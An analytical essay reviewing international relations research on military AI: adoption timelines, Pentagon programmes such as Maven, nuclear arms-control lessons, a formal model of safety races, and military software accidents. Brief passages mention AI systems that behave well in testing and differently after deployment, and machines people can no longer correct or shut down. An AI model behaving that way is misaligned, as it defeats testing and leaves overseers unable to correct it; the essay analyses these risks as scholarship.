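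The paper's example of the indirect effect is mass production. Electric motors helped factories standardise their work, and American industry made more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany together. Allied planners made German electricity one of their main bombing targets because so many industries needed it. These facts show that war production depended on electricity, but not how much of the American advantage came from electricity rather than from the country's size, its oil or its distance from enemy bombers.

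### Britain, Russia and the submarine

To find out whether civilian industry mattered, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia, a major military power whose electrical industry was weak. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. It had no leading electrical company and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers, which its factories could not replace when the war cut off supplies.

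The consequences were clearest in August 1914 at Tannenberg, where Germany destroyed a Russian army and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt radio messages, so the Germans could listen to their marching orders. Ding and Dafoe cite a former US Army signals chief and a military historian who blamed the defeat largely on the near absence of signal communication. Other historians put more weight on Russia's hurried mobilisation and the poor cooperation between its generals, which better radios would not have fixed.

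The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this weakness. It paid for research and foreign travel, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers. Some results were excellent. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian navy's mine school. In 1904 Russia became the first country to jam enemy radio in battle. But the mine specialists were one of the few such groups in the country, and their skill did not spread to the rest of the armed forces. This is probably the article's best evidence, because it shows a determined military succeeding at isolated applications but failing at general electrification, as the theory predicts.

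The British evidence includes the case files of over eight thousand men who appealed against conscription at the Middlesex tribunal between 1916 and 1918. Some argued that they served the country better in their existing jobs. Electrical workers made up a far larger share of this group than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines, which Ding and Dafoe take as a sign of how much Britain's war effort relied on civilian electricians. This is an original use of the archive, but Middlesex was a poor place to make the comparison. The county bordered London and had plenty of electrical firms, while Britain made most of its steel in places like Sheffield and built many of its submarines at Barrow, where tribunals would have heard from a different mix of workers.

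Ding and Dafoe use the submarine to answer the objection that Russia failed with electricity because it was backward in general, not because electricity was a general-purpose technology. The submarine entered service in the same period and also changed naval warfare, but it had few uses and almost no civilian market. If general poverty or a conservative officer corps explained Russia's electrical failure, Russia should have failed with submarines too.

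Russia did fairly well with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War and in 1912 launched the *Krab*, the first submarine designed to lay mines. In the Baltic, its *Bars* class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there over the whole war. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia trailed Britain by less in submarines than in electricity, and that a small group of skilled engineers was enough to run the submarines.

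The sinkings are a poor measure of this gap because the British sank more ships with fewer boats. They had to slip past German patrols to enter the Baltic and never had more than a handful of submarines there. The comparison also has a weakness that Ding and Dafoe mention only in a footnote. Russia depended on Germany for the diesel-electric engines that gave submarines stronger propulsion, and the outbreak of war exposed this dependence. Submarines of the time ran on electric motors and batteries when submerged, so electricity was part of the technology that was meant to contrast with it.

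The choice of starting date matters as well. Ding and Dafoe find that submarines spread quickly, because leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913, only 13 years after the US Navy introduced the *Holland*, the first modern type. But inventors had been building submarines for much longer, and a hand-cranked one sank a Union warship in the American Civil War. Counting from that attack gives a delay of about fifty years, which is not obviously shorter than the delay for electricity.

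### How much one case can carry

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case and describe their work as a building block. One case can show that a mechanism exists, and the Russian evidence does this reasonably well, but a single case cannot show how often the mechanism decides the balance of power.

Electricity is also an unusual test case, because economists developed the idea of a long delay partly by studying it. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison between the dynamo and the computer famous in 1990. A delay in the military use of electricity is less surprising than one in a technology that played no part in shaping the theory. The steam engine and the computer would have been more independent tests.

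Comparing Britain with Germany would have been a harder test of the theory than comparing it with Russia. Germany had a larger electrical industry than Britain in 1914, including two giant firms, Siemens and AEG, so its armed forces should have gained more from electricity. But the most impressive wartime uses of radio in the article are British. Germany may have done better in other applications, or Britain's long experience with undersea telegraph cables may explain its success with radio. Without this comparison, it is hard to know whether an army keeps gaining as its country's industrial base grows, or whether the base only has to reach a minimum that Russia missed.

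### The forecast for the 2050s

Articles published in 2017 and 2018, including Horowitz's, had suggested that AI would transform military power within ten to twenty years, or by about 2027 to 2038. Ding and Dafoe thought this was far too early. The current wave of AI began in the early 2010s with advances in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Electric power took off in American industry about four decades after the first major inventions, and the same delay would put AI's transformation of military power around the 2050s.

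The 2050s are better read as an illustration than as a precise prediction, because the date depends on which precedent is used. The four-decade delay behind it comes from the civilian economy. By the article's own account, electricity spread across a wide range of military uses only during the Second World War, some 75 years after the dynamo of 1866. The same delay would put the equivalent for AI in the late 2080s. If AI instead followed radio in the British navy, widespread adoption would come in the late 2030s. Ding and Dafoe wrote that the delay "could" last until the 2050s if AI followed electricity's timeline, and they noted evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity.

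Ding and Dafoe had a draft in circulation by June 2021, and the journal received their revised text on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the US Defense Department used generative AI. That December, the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI models. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the platform (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Another official count from the same week recorded over two million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

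Giving someone a login is closer to acquiring a technology than to changing how a military works. The department introduced the platform partly for back-office work, and an official estimated that about 500,000 people, or one in six, used generative AI roughly daily. That is a better measure of adoption than the total, though it doesn't show whether anyone has reorganised their work.

The Maven Smart System is a stronger challenge to the forecast. The software company Palantir built it to combine intelligence from many sources and speed up target selection. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior official who said that its users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, after the United States went to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or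 about 340 a day. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's claim that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, a kind of reorganisation that user numbers don't measure.

These are officials' descriptions of their own programme, and nobody can tell from the number of targets how many the military would have hit without Maven or whether hitting them brought victory closer. Even so, an AI system is now part of how the United States fights. It is mainly used for intelligence and decision-making, two of the areas where Ding and Dafoe expected AI to matter more than in weapons themselves. Horowitz also deserves credit for expecting in 2018, when Project Maven was an effort to analyse drone video, that armed forces would accept it easily because it threatened nobody's high-status job.

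Other parts of the American experience are consistent with a long delay. Stanley said the department was good at using AI tactically but not at connecting its data on logistics, procurement and the early supply chain, and wondered whether supplies could sustain such a pace of strikes for months or years. The indirect effect through industry has therefore hardly begun to show. The office that runs Maven was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found in November that the Pentagon would not confirm who directed the Maven programme, and a source suggested that several other senior posts were empty.

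Computing power is a further constraint. James Mazol, a senior research official, said that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and it has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones. The US Army once faced a similar problem with electricity. It preferred direct current for its coastal forts while civilian utilities were moving to alternating current, but eventually switched because separate systems cost too much. Secrecy makes it harder for the Pentagon to rely on civilian infrastructure this time. The need for special data centres also weakens Drezner's assumption that a general-purpose technology is cheap to adopt, and brings the world closer to Horowitz's second scenario, in which computing costs favour the rich.

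The 2050s now look too late for direct uses of AI in the American armed forces, and the forecasts from 2017 and 2018 look more accurate. The 2050s remain plausible for the slower changes in logistics and military production. American figures are not enough to tell whether gaps between countries will narrow, because that depends just as much on what rivals do.

### Capability and adoption

The forecast is about when armed forces will have made thorough use of AI, not when AI systems will be able to do a given task. Ding and Dafoe criticised other writers for confusing rapid technical progress with rapid military adoption. Technical progress since 2022 has been very fast, but that alone does not refute them.

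Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best recent case for separating AI's capabilities from its effects on society, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For instance, AI might greatly speed up drug discovery, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's capability on tasks whose results are easy to check and its capability on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. The next generation of models could change that result without affecting the argument about organisations.

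An earlier essay by two of the same authors, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), attributed long delays in adopting AI in many fields largely to safety concerns. Choosing targets in a war is about as dangerous as any use of AI, but Maven's use grew fastest after fighting began. Armed forces may take risks in an emergency that a hospital would refuse, so estimates based on peacetime organisations could understate how quickly they adopt AI. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this because they treat bottlenecks as something institutions can change.

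Ding has continued to take a long view of technological change. Ding's research page describes a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", a weakness at spreading new technology through its economy, and a prizewinning 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The book argues that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, which depended more on many ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. A working paper finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and people between its civilian and defence industries, contrary to what many American policymakers believe. In an April 2025 interview (Wang 2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*), Ding said that it was still "very early days" for AI in both economies and armed forces and that a lag of several decades was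 normal.

Reviewing the book in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner objected that governments cannot easily tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that few politicians plan for results decades away. Ding replied that researchers can detect some of these technologies early by counting how many kinds of patent mention them, and that policymakers were responsible for putting the findings into practice.

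Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised a question that matters more for the 2050s: whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so fast that its own self-replication could drive its spread. An AI system can write the software that connects it to an army's databases and teach people how to use it, whereas a dynamo could not rewire a factory or train an electrician. Armies can also use AI through computers and networks they already own. By April 2026, Pentagon staff had made 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil to help with their jobs, according to Harper. AI may therefore shorten delays caused by scarce skills and missing software, but it can do less about those caused by officers who fear losing authority or data centres that have not been built.

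Dafoe and many others later wrote a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on AI safety, in which they considered it plausible that AI would match or exceed nearly all skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks by 2030. This is a much earlier date, but for capability rather than military adoption. Slow military adoption is compatible with that forecast if organisations remain the bottleneck, but much harder to reconcile with it if such systems can do most of the adapting themselves.

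## Races, accidents and safety cooperation between rival states

The faster armed forces adopt AI, the less time governments have to agree on limits to its use. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas looked to nuclear weapons for evidence that such limits can work. Over the next seven years, other researchers from the same network wrote in IR journals about rivals who cut corners on safety, military systems that fail, and enemies who help each other prevent accidents. These subjects are much closer to the AI safety community's worries than aircraft engines or electricity, but most of the evidence again comes from other technologies.

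### Three lessons from nuclear weapons

Maas's first lesson is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states have built them into institutions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Nearly all other countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire them, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built.

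It is hard to tell how much of this the norm achieved. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Japan and West Germany could have built one, but they had less need to because they had American protection. Software spreads more easily than plutonium, so physical scarcity would do less to reinforce a norm against some military use of AI.

The second lesson concerns epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share an understanding of a technical problem and bring it to governments. Maas argues that such a network can set arms control in motion if it is well organised. The standard example is the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Around 1960, American strategists worked out that these defences could make both superpowers less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The Soviet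 premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967. But Soviet scientists had been hearing it from American colleagues at private conferences, and their government signed the treaty five years later. The experts probably deserve some of the credit, but both governments also wanted to avoid paying for systems that might not work.

Maas bases his third lesson on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one fault quickly sets off another. False alarms of nuclear attack are the main military evidence. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes one from 1979, when data from a training tape entered the American missile warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate.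 Maas expects many military uses of AI to be vulnerable in the same way. He concludes that promising to keep a human in control is mostly inadequate as a safeguard, because the human may have only minutes to understand a failure that nobody foresaw.

An obvious objection to such cooperation is that AI is much harder to define and inspect than a nuclear weapon. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it chooses its own targets or waits for an order, and its owner can change the software after they leave. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, points out that AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses outside weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, although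 states might agree on limits in specific cases.

The journal version of their paper, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), distinguishes between how desirable a limit is and how feasible it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it is, including the harm it does to civilians and to international stability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have been far more willing to give up chemical weapons because those are less useful. Past nuclear restraint is therefore weak evidence about AI unless the AI application is about as useful, frightening and easy to check as nuclear weapons.

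Nuclear arms control is also a less encouraging example than it once was. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that the comparison with AI became popular again after several nuclear treaties had collapsed. Some of the people McNamara describes find the comparison helpful for understanding competition over AI, while others think it distracts from the new arrangements that AI needs.

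The objection most weakens Maas's first lesson, because states are unlikely to keep to a norm if they cannot see whether others are breaking it. It affects his other lessons less, since experts can persuade governments even when a weapon is hard to inspect, and complex systems can fail with or without a treaty. Some researchers hope to make AI easier to inspect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists a July 2025 publication on verification and describes continuing work on how states could check compliance with AI agreements. Chips are the most promising place to start because they are physical objects.

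### A race between two states

Without a treaty, rivals have to decide for themselves how careful to be. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled this decision mathematically in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They built on "Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 Future of Humanity Institute model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the earlier model, the developer with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so a state that is behind can still win.

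Two states race to develop the same dangerous technology. Each has a fixed research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Being careful slows a state down, so its performance is x − s. The winner then uses the technology. With probability s this goes well, and otherwise a disaster hurts both states equally.

A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins and the technology works, it gets 1 − η. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for enmity, which is close to 0 for states that hardly mind losing to each other and 1 for a state that regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster. The payoff that state i can expect against state j is:

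E[uᵢ] = sᵢ × Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × Pr(j wins)

The chance of winning depends on performance, k, and on a number m that measures how decisive a lead is:

Pr(i wins) = e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning the race. As m grows, even a tiny lead is enough to win. So more safety makes victory more valuable but less likely, and each state has to find the best compromise.

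A state's choice depends on whether it knows both states' capabilities (public information) or only its own (private information). Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which neither state knows even its own capability, which they regard as an extreme case.

For example, suppose that even the smallest lead always wins, as in the 2016 model, that enmity is 0.5, and that the leading state has a capability of 0.8. Under public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the rival's capability is 0.6, the lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

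The rival chooses 0.2, which gives both states a performance of 0.4. It could win by being slightly less careful, but it would then have only a 20% chance of getting 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of getting 0.5, which is worth the same, so it has no reason to be less careful. The leader has no reason to be more careful either, because it would then lose the race to its more reckless rival.

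Under private information, the leader knows nothing about its rival, so it cannot adjust to it. Its safety level is its own capability divided by (1 + enmity), or about 0.53.

| Rival's capability | Chance of disaster if capabilities are public | Chance of disaster if they are private |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 47% |

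Revealing capabilities therefore makes states race harder if they turn out to be close, but lets a state be careful if it turns out to be far ahead. If each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk over all possible pairs is about 42% with public information and 56% with private information. Secrecy is worse on average here because a weak state cuts corners against every rival, including those weaker than itself.

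Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this advantage of openness reverses when the race is highly decisive, provided that enmity is high and capabilities vary widely enough. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous condition when decisiveness (m) rises above about 6. In the 2016 model, openness was more dangerous between bitter enemies. In the newer model, whether that holds depends on how much a small lead is worth.

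Decisiveness alone can make disaster much more likely. Suppose two states with an enmity of 0.5 are equally capable and know it. If m is 8, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 69% chance of winning, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. If m is 20, the same lead gives an 88% chance of winning, so both cut safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each state still wins half the time, so neither gains from the cut.

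In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's tests can cause one too, and both states then become less careful, because a state's caution slows only that state but benefits its rival as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider governments that care less about a disaster, and suggest that autocracies may be among them. A democracy racing such a government becomes less careful than it would be against another democracy.

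### What the historical races show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four episodes. In their account of the intercontinental missile race of the 1950s, capabilities were private and Americans thought they were far behind. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed him. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while they had 40. They went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The space race is the example of public information and a small gap, because the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead.

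The paper uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its example of a large gap that everyone knows about. Under the treaty, countries far from having a bomb openly accept that position in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Its example of a small gap that others did not know about is South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which built six bombs without setting off a race.

These episodes fit the categories reasonably well, but they are weak evidence about safety. Building too many missiles is dangerous in a different way from building them carelessly, and the article has little on how safe the missiles were. The risks of the space race fell mostly on the astronauts. None of the four episodes comes close to the disaster in the model, which harms every state equally.

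The atomic bomb fits the model more closely. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 44 tons to one pound, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more certain that a bomb would work, and their research became secret and urgent. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it almost certainly would not, but some still worried until the first test in 1945. The model predicts this pattern when a race becomes more decisive.

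According to a footnote in the article, the Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. This is the most awkward fact for the theory, under which a state with no serious competitor should have slowed down. Momentum inside the project or American thinking about the Soviet Union may explain why the United States did not, but the model includes neither.

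Applying the model to AI raises further problems. Safety research sometimes makes an AI system more useful as well as less dangerous, whereas in the model every gain in safety reduces speed. Companies do most of the racing, and they answer to investors and courts as well as governments. Most importantly, a state in the model knows exactly how likely its choice is to end in disaster. Nobody can calculate that probability for a highly advanced AI system, so a developer that thinks it has chosen a safety level of 0.9 may have chosen 0.5.

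In the model, whether an official should publish a country's AI capabilities also depends on how far apart the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth, and experts disagree about both. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against hype about rapid progress, because a state that expects a decisive race will take more risks. They cited a survey in which experts gave even odds of AI outperforming people at all jobs by 2060. Progress since then has been much faster than that survey suggested. The logic of the warning still holds, but by late 2026 a government could reasonably conclude, even without hype, that the race had become more decisive.

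A June 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), presented the same analysis as being about AI. The published version is about a "powerful, dangerous new military technology", with AI as one example. Open Philanthropy and a Stanford programme on existential risks supported the research.

Two related models show when rivals can avoid racing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind will often not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a bargain in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, without outside enforcement. If being first brings large rewards, the bargain works only when the gap between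 the two states is neither too large nor too small. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with help for civilian nuclear power.

### Helping an enemy keep its weapons safe

A bargain of this kind assumes that the leader can share what it knows. In "Keep Your Enemies Safer", published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in 2024, Ding asks when that is possible. The evidence again comes from nuclear weapons. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion anywhere would threaten everyone, so the United States has good reason to help other nuclear powers prevent one, but it has only sometimes done so and has at other times refused.

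Existing explanations focus on the motives of the state giving the help. It might face criticism at home for helping an enemy, or fear that the recipient will learn how to build better bombs. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters. A description of the idea is enough to share a simple device, but sharing a complex one requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down.

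Locks on nuclear weapons are an example. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting weapons with coded locks to stop anyone from using them without permission. A competent engineer who heard the idea could design one independently. Later locks were built so deeply into the warhead that explaining them properly risked revealing how the warhead worked. Scientists from the two sides would have to work together long enough to learn what they could safely discuss, which takes trust.

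Ding tests the argument on four cases, using archives and interviews with people in senior positions.

| Recipient | Years | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared through a long-running exchange between experts |

The most persuasive comparison is between the Soviet Union and China. The United States helped the Soviet Union in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis but refused China in the 1990s, when relations were far less dangerous, which suggests that hostility was not the main obstacle. The two cases involving Moscow also show that states can share a complex technology if they have a suitable process. Here that process was the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which brought American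 and Russian specialists together for over a decade.

Politics could still explain much of the difference between the three later cases. Russia in the 1990s was short of money, and Washington was already paying to secure its nuclear materials. American relations with China suffered after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and a spying scandal ended contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories a decade later. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States immediately imposed sanctions. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. A case in which the United States withheld a simple technology, or shared a complex one with a hostile state, would help separate the two explanations, but the four cases include neither.

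The distinction between simple and complex technologies is useful for thinking about AI. A laboratory can publish a test for dangerous capabilities, and a rival can run it without meeting anyone from the laboratory. Advice on how to train a model to behave reliably may depend much more on tacit knowledge, and experts who gave it might reveal how their own models work. A better method for getting a model to follow instructions could also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a nuclear bomb more powerful. A government could therefore have good reason to withhold some safety techniques even if its scientists trusted the other side completely.

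### Software and military accidents

States also have to keep their own systems safe. In *Machine Failing*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, Ding examines how software contributes to military accidents. He cites Maas's earlier work as an example of the normal-accidents view and sets out to improve on it. The main alternative in the literature is research on high-reliability organisations, such as American nuclear submarine crews, which seem to avoid accidents by deferring to experienced operators and learning from mistakes.

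Ding objects that both schools start their analysis too late, after armed forces have begun using the system. According to one study of military aviation accidents, 70 to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety are made while designers are still working out the concept. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and users try it near the end, when major changes cost too much.

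In the most deadly of the article's cases, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air flight 655 for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Aegis did not display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times while they believed they were under attack.

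Matt Jaffe, an engineer and Vietnam veteran who worked for the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had argued for such a display and "wound up literally screaming at my boss" about it. He recalled that the Navy had discussed the requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown never mentions RCA. According to a footnote in *Machine Failing*, the managers worried about limited screen space, too much information for the crew and whether the radar could measure the change accurately, and Jaffe's supervisor said the Navy had never asked for the display.

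Two other accidents follow a similar pattern. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the twelve Patriot air defence engagements involved friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. Tests had shown that a Patriot could misidentify an aircraft as a missile. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors, after the crew lost track of which station controlled the steering. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own specialists in how people use machines.

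For contrast, Ding looks at the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when more than 120,000 people left by air. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, had used repeated trials with users to develop the program that planned the flights. When the program struggled with the number of flights, the unit fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that a mistake would more likely have sent a plane to the wrong airport than killed anyone.

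Ding uses the example that counts most against the normal-accidents view only to introduce the argument. In 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia because a Patriot's computer had gradually lost track of time. The accident was understandable and avoidable, since specialists knew about the fault and had already written a fix. They had not treated the fault as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

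The cases do not show how much the waterfall method raises the risk of accidents. The Pentagon used it for most of its software for decades, including many programs that never caused a fatal accident, so finding it behind three accidents is not surprising. A stronger test would compare the accident rates of similar systems that contractors developed in different ways. Ding's evidence is better at showing how bad design contributed to these accidents. Process tracing, which follows the steps from cause to effect within a case, can reasonably do that.

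Armed forces will use AI through screens, alerts and controls much like those on the *Vincennes*, so these lessons should apply well to systems that recommend targets or sort intelligence. They apply less well to loss of control. Aegis was confusing, but it had no aims of its own, and if sailors had tried it earlier, they could have told the designers what was wrong. Early trials would give much weaker protection against a system that behaved well during testing and differently afterwards. Frequent updates to AI can also create problems as well as fix them, because retraining a model to correct one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere.

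### Industry associations and Chinese safety standards

"Reputation Collectives", a 2026 article by Ding and Dennis Li in the *Review of International Political Economy*, opens with China's remarkably good safety record in nuclear power and civil aviation. Many analysts nonetheless expect China to be the most likely source of a major accident with a new technology. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, Ding said that American aviation officials had even held China up as a model when advising India.

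Ding and Li partly credit international industry associations. In some industries, one company's accident damages all the others, as Chernobyl damaged nuclear companies everywhere in 1986, so well-run companies have a selfish reason to help badly run ones. Three years later, nuclear operators set up a world association that sends experts from one company to inspect another's plants and keeps the reports confidential. Ding and Li argue that such associations improve safety by paying some of the cost for companies that are behind and by protecting members from public criticism.

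Earlier research had concentrated on associations that work more like exclusive clubs, denying the benefits of membership to any company that does not meet a high standard. Such clubs can reward companies that are already careful, but they do little for those most likely to have an accident. Ding and Li compare the two mechanisms in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals. China's safety record is much worse in chemicals than in the other two industries. In 2015, explosions at a warehouse for dangerous goods in Tianjin killed 173 people.

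The Chinese government could also have produced much of this difference. It owns the country's nuclear operators and largest airlines, whereas the chemical industry includes thousands of smaller companies that are harder to supervise. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the Chinese government stopped approving new nuclear plants while it checked the existing ones. An association may have taught Chinese engineers what to do, and the state could make sure they did it. Both explanations could be true, but if state control mattered, China's experience would be harder to repeat in a country with a weaker government.

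AI companies only partly share a reputation. If one company's model gives dangerous advice, customers can switch to another's, so a small accident may help competitors, but a disaster serious enough to bring strict regulation would hurt them all. The theory therefore implies that AI companies would cooperate more readily on preventing catastrophes than on preventing everyday faults. But a nuclear operator gives away little of commercial or military value when it teaches a foreign operator to run reactors safely. An American AI company that gave similar help to a Chinese one might be helping a direct competitor, and its government might not allow it.

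Contacts between the two countries on AI safety have so far depended more on scientists than on companies. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. Leading figures in Chinese AI later joined international discussions, such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, while building support at home. Despite its name, the association therefore seems to resemble the expert networks in Maas's second lesson more than the industry bodies that Ding and Li studied. The association took several years to form, and the limits on missile defences came more than a decade after American strategists first argued for them.

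## Framing adaptation: translation, dilution or concealment

Warhead locks, steering controls and reactor inspections are very different from machines that people can no longer correct or shut down. Researchers who fear such machines but want to publish in a security studies journal have to restate their question in that journal's concepts, cases and literature. Academics do this whenever they write outside their own field, and this framing adaptation may leave the original question intact or replace it with an easier one.

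There are at least three ways to read the change in framing when AI governance researchers write for security studies journals. Translation means that the question stays the same and only the vocabulary changes. Dilution means that the author's distinctive concern drops out, though the article may still be a good one on another subject. Concealment means that the author hides a motive from readers who would want to know it. All three readings assume that the author began with a worry about advanced AI. On the rival view, the researchers were international relations scholars asking ordinary questions in their field, so they had nothing to adapt.

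Translation is the most likely reading if the author had already asked the question plainly elsewhere and the answer would help someone with the original worry. The article is diluted if someone with that worry could learn that it was completely wrong and not change their mind about anything. Concealment needs stronger evidence, such as a false affiliation or a private account of the research that contradicts the public one. Leaving out the motive is not enough, since scholars of nuclear deterrence seldom begin an article by saying they fear nuclear war. The rival view gains support if the author studied similar questions before becoming interested in AI, or if colleagues with no ties to the community chose the same subjects.

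Members of the AI safety community have disagreed about wording. When someone suggested talking about AI "accidents" because the term was more appealing, a critic objected that researchers might agree but be thinking only of self-driving cars.

### What Dafoe wrote for the community

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) predicted that AI would probably outperform people at most important tasks within the century. He asked readers to suppose that in a year's time a leading laboratory expected to reach superhuman ability in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within another 6 to 24 months, a situation someone would need to have prepared for. He said he focused on extreme risks partly because he was writing for people who prioritized them, including many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He added that this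 focus did not necessarily mean extreme risks were likely.

The agenda describes four possible catastrophes. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian government very hard to remove. AI could push great powers into war, perhaps nuclear war, by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first or by speeding up a crisis until nobody can manage it. Superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values could cause human extinction. Dafoe thought this danger much greater if laboratories and countries were racing. Finally, competition could gradually force everyone to sacrifice what they value to keep up.

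Only the extinction scenario involves loss of control, so an article could omit loss of control and still be about one of the catastrophes on the list. Garfinkel and Dafoe's article on attack and defence is relevant to great-power war. Their 2024 article with MacInnes, about how competition and technology shape the way states organise themselves, is close to the worry about competition. Dafoe said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, that when one group gains an advantage, the others eventually have to copy that group or lose their resources to it.

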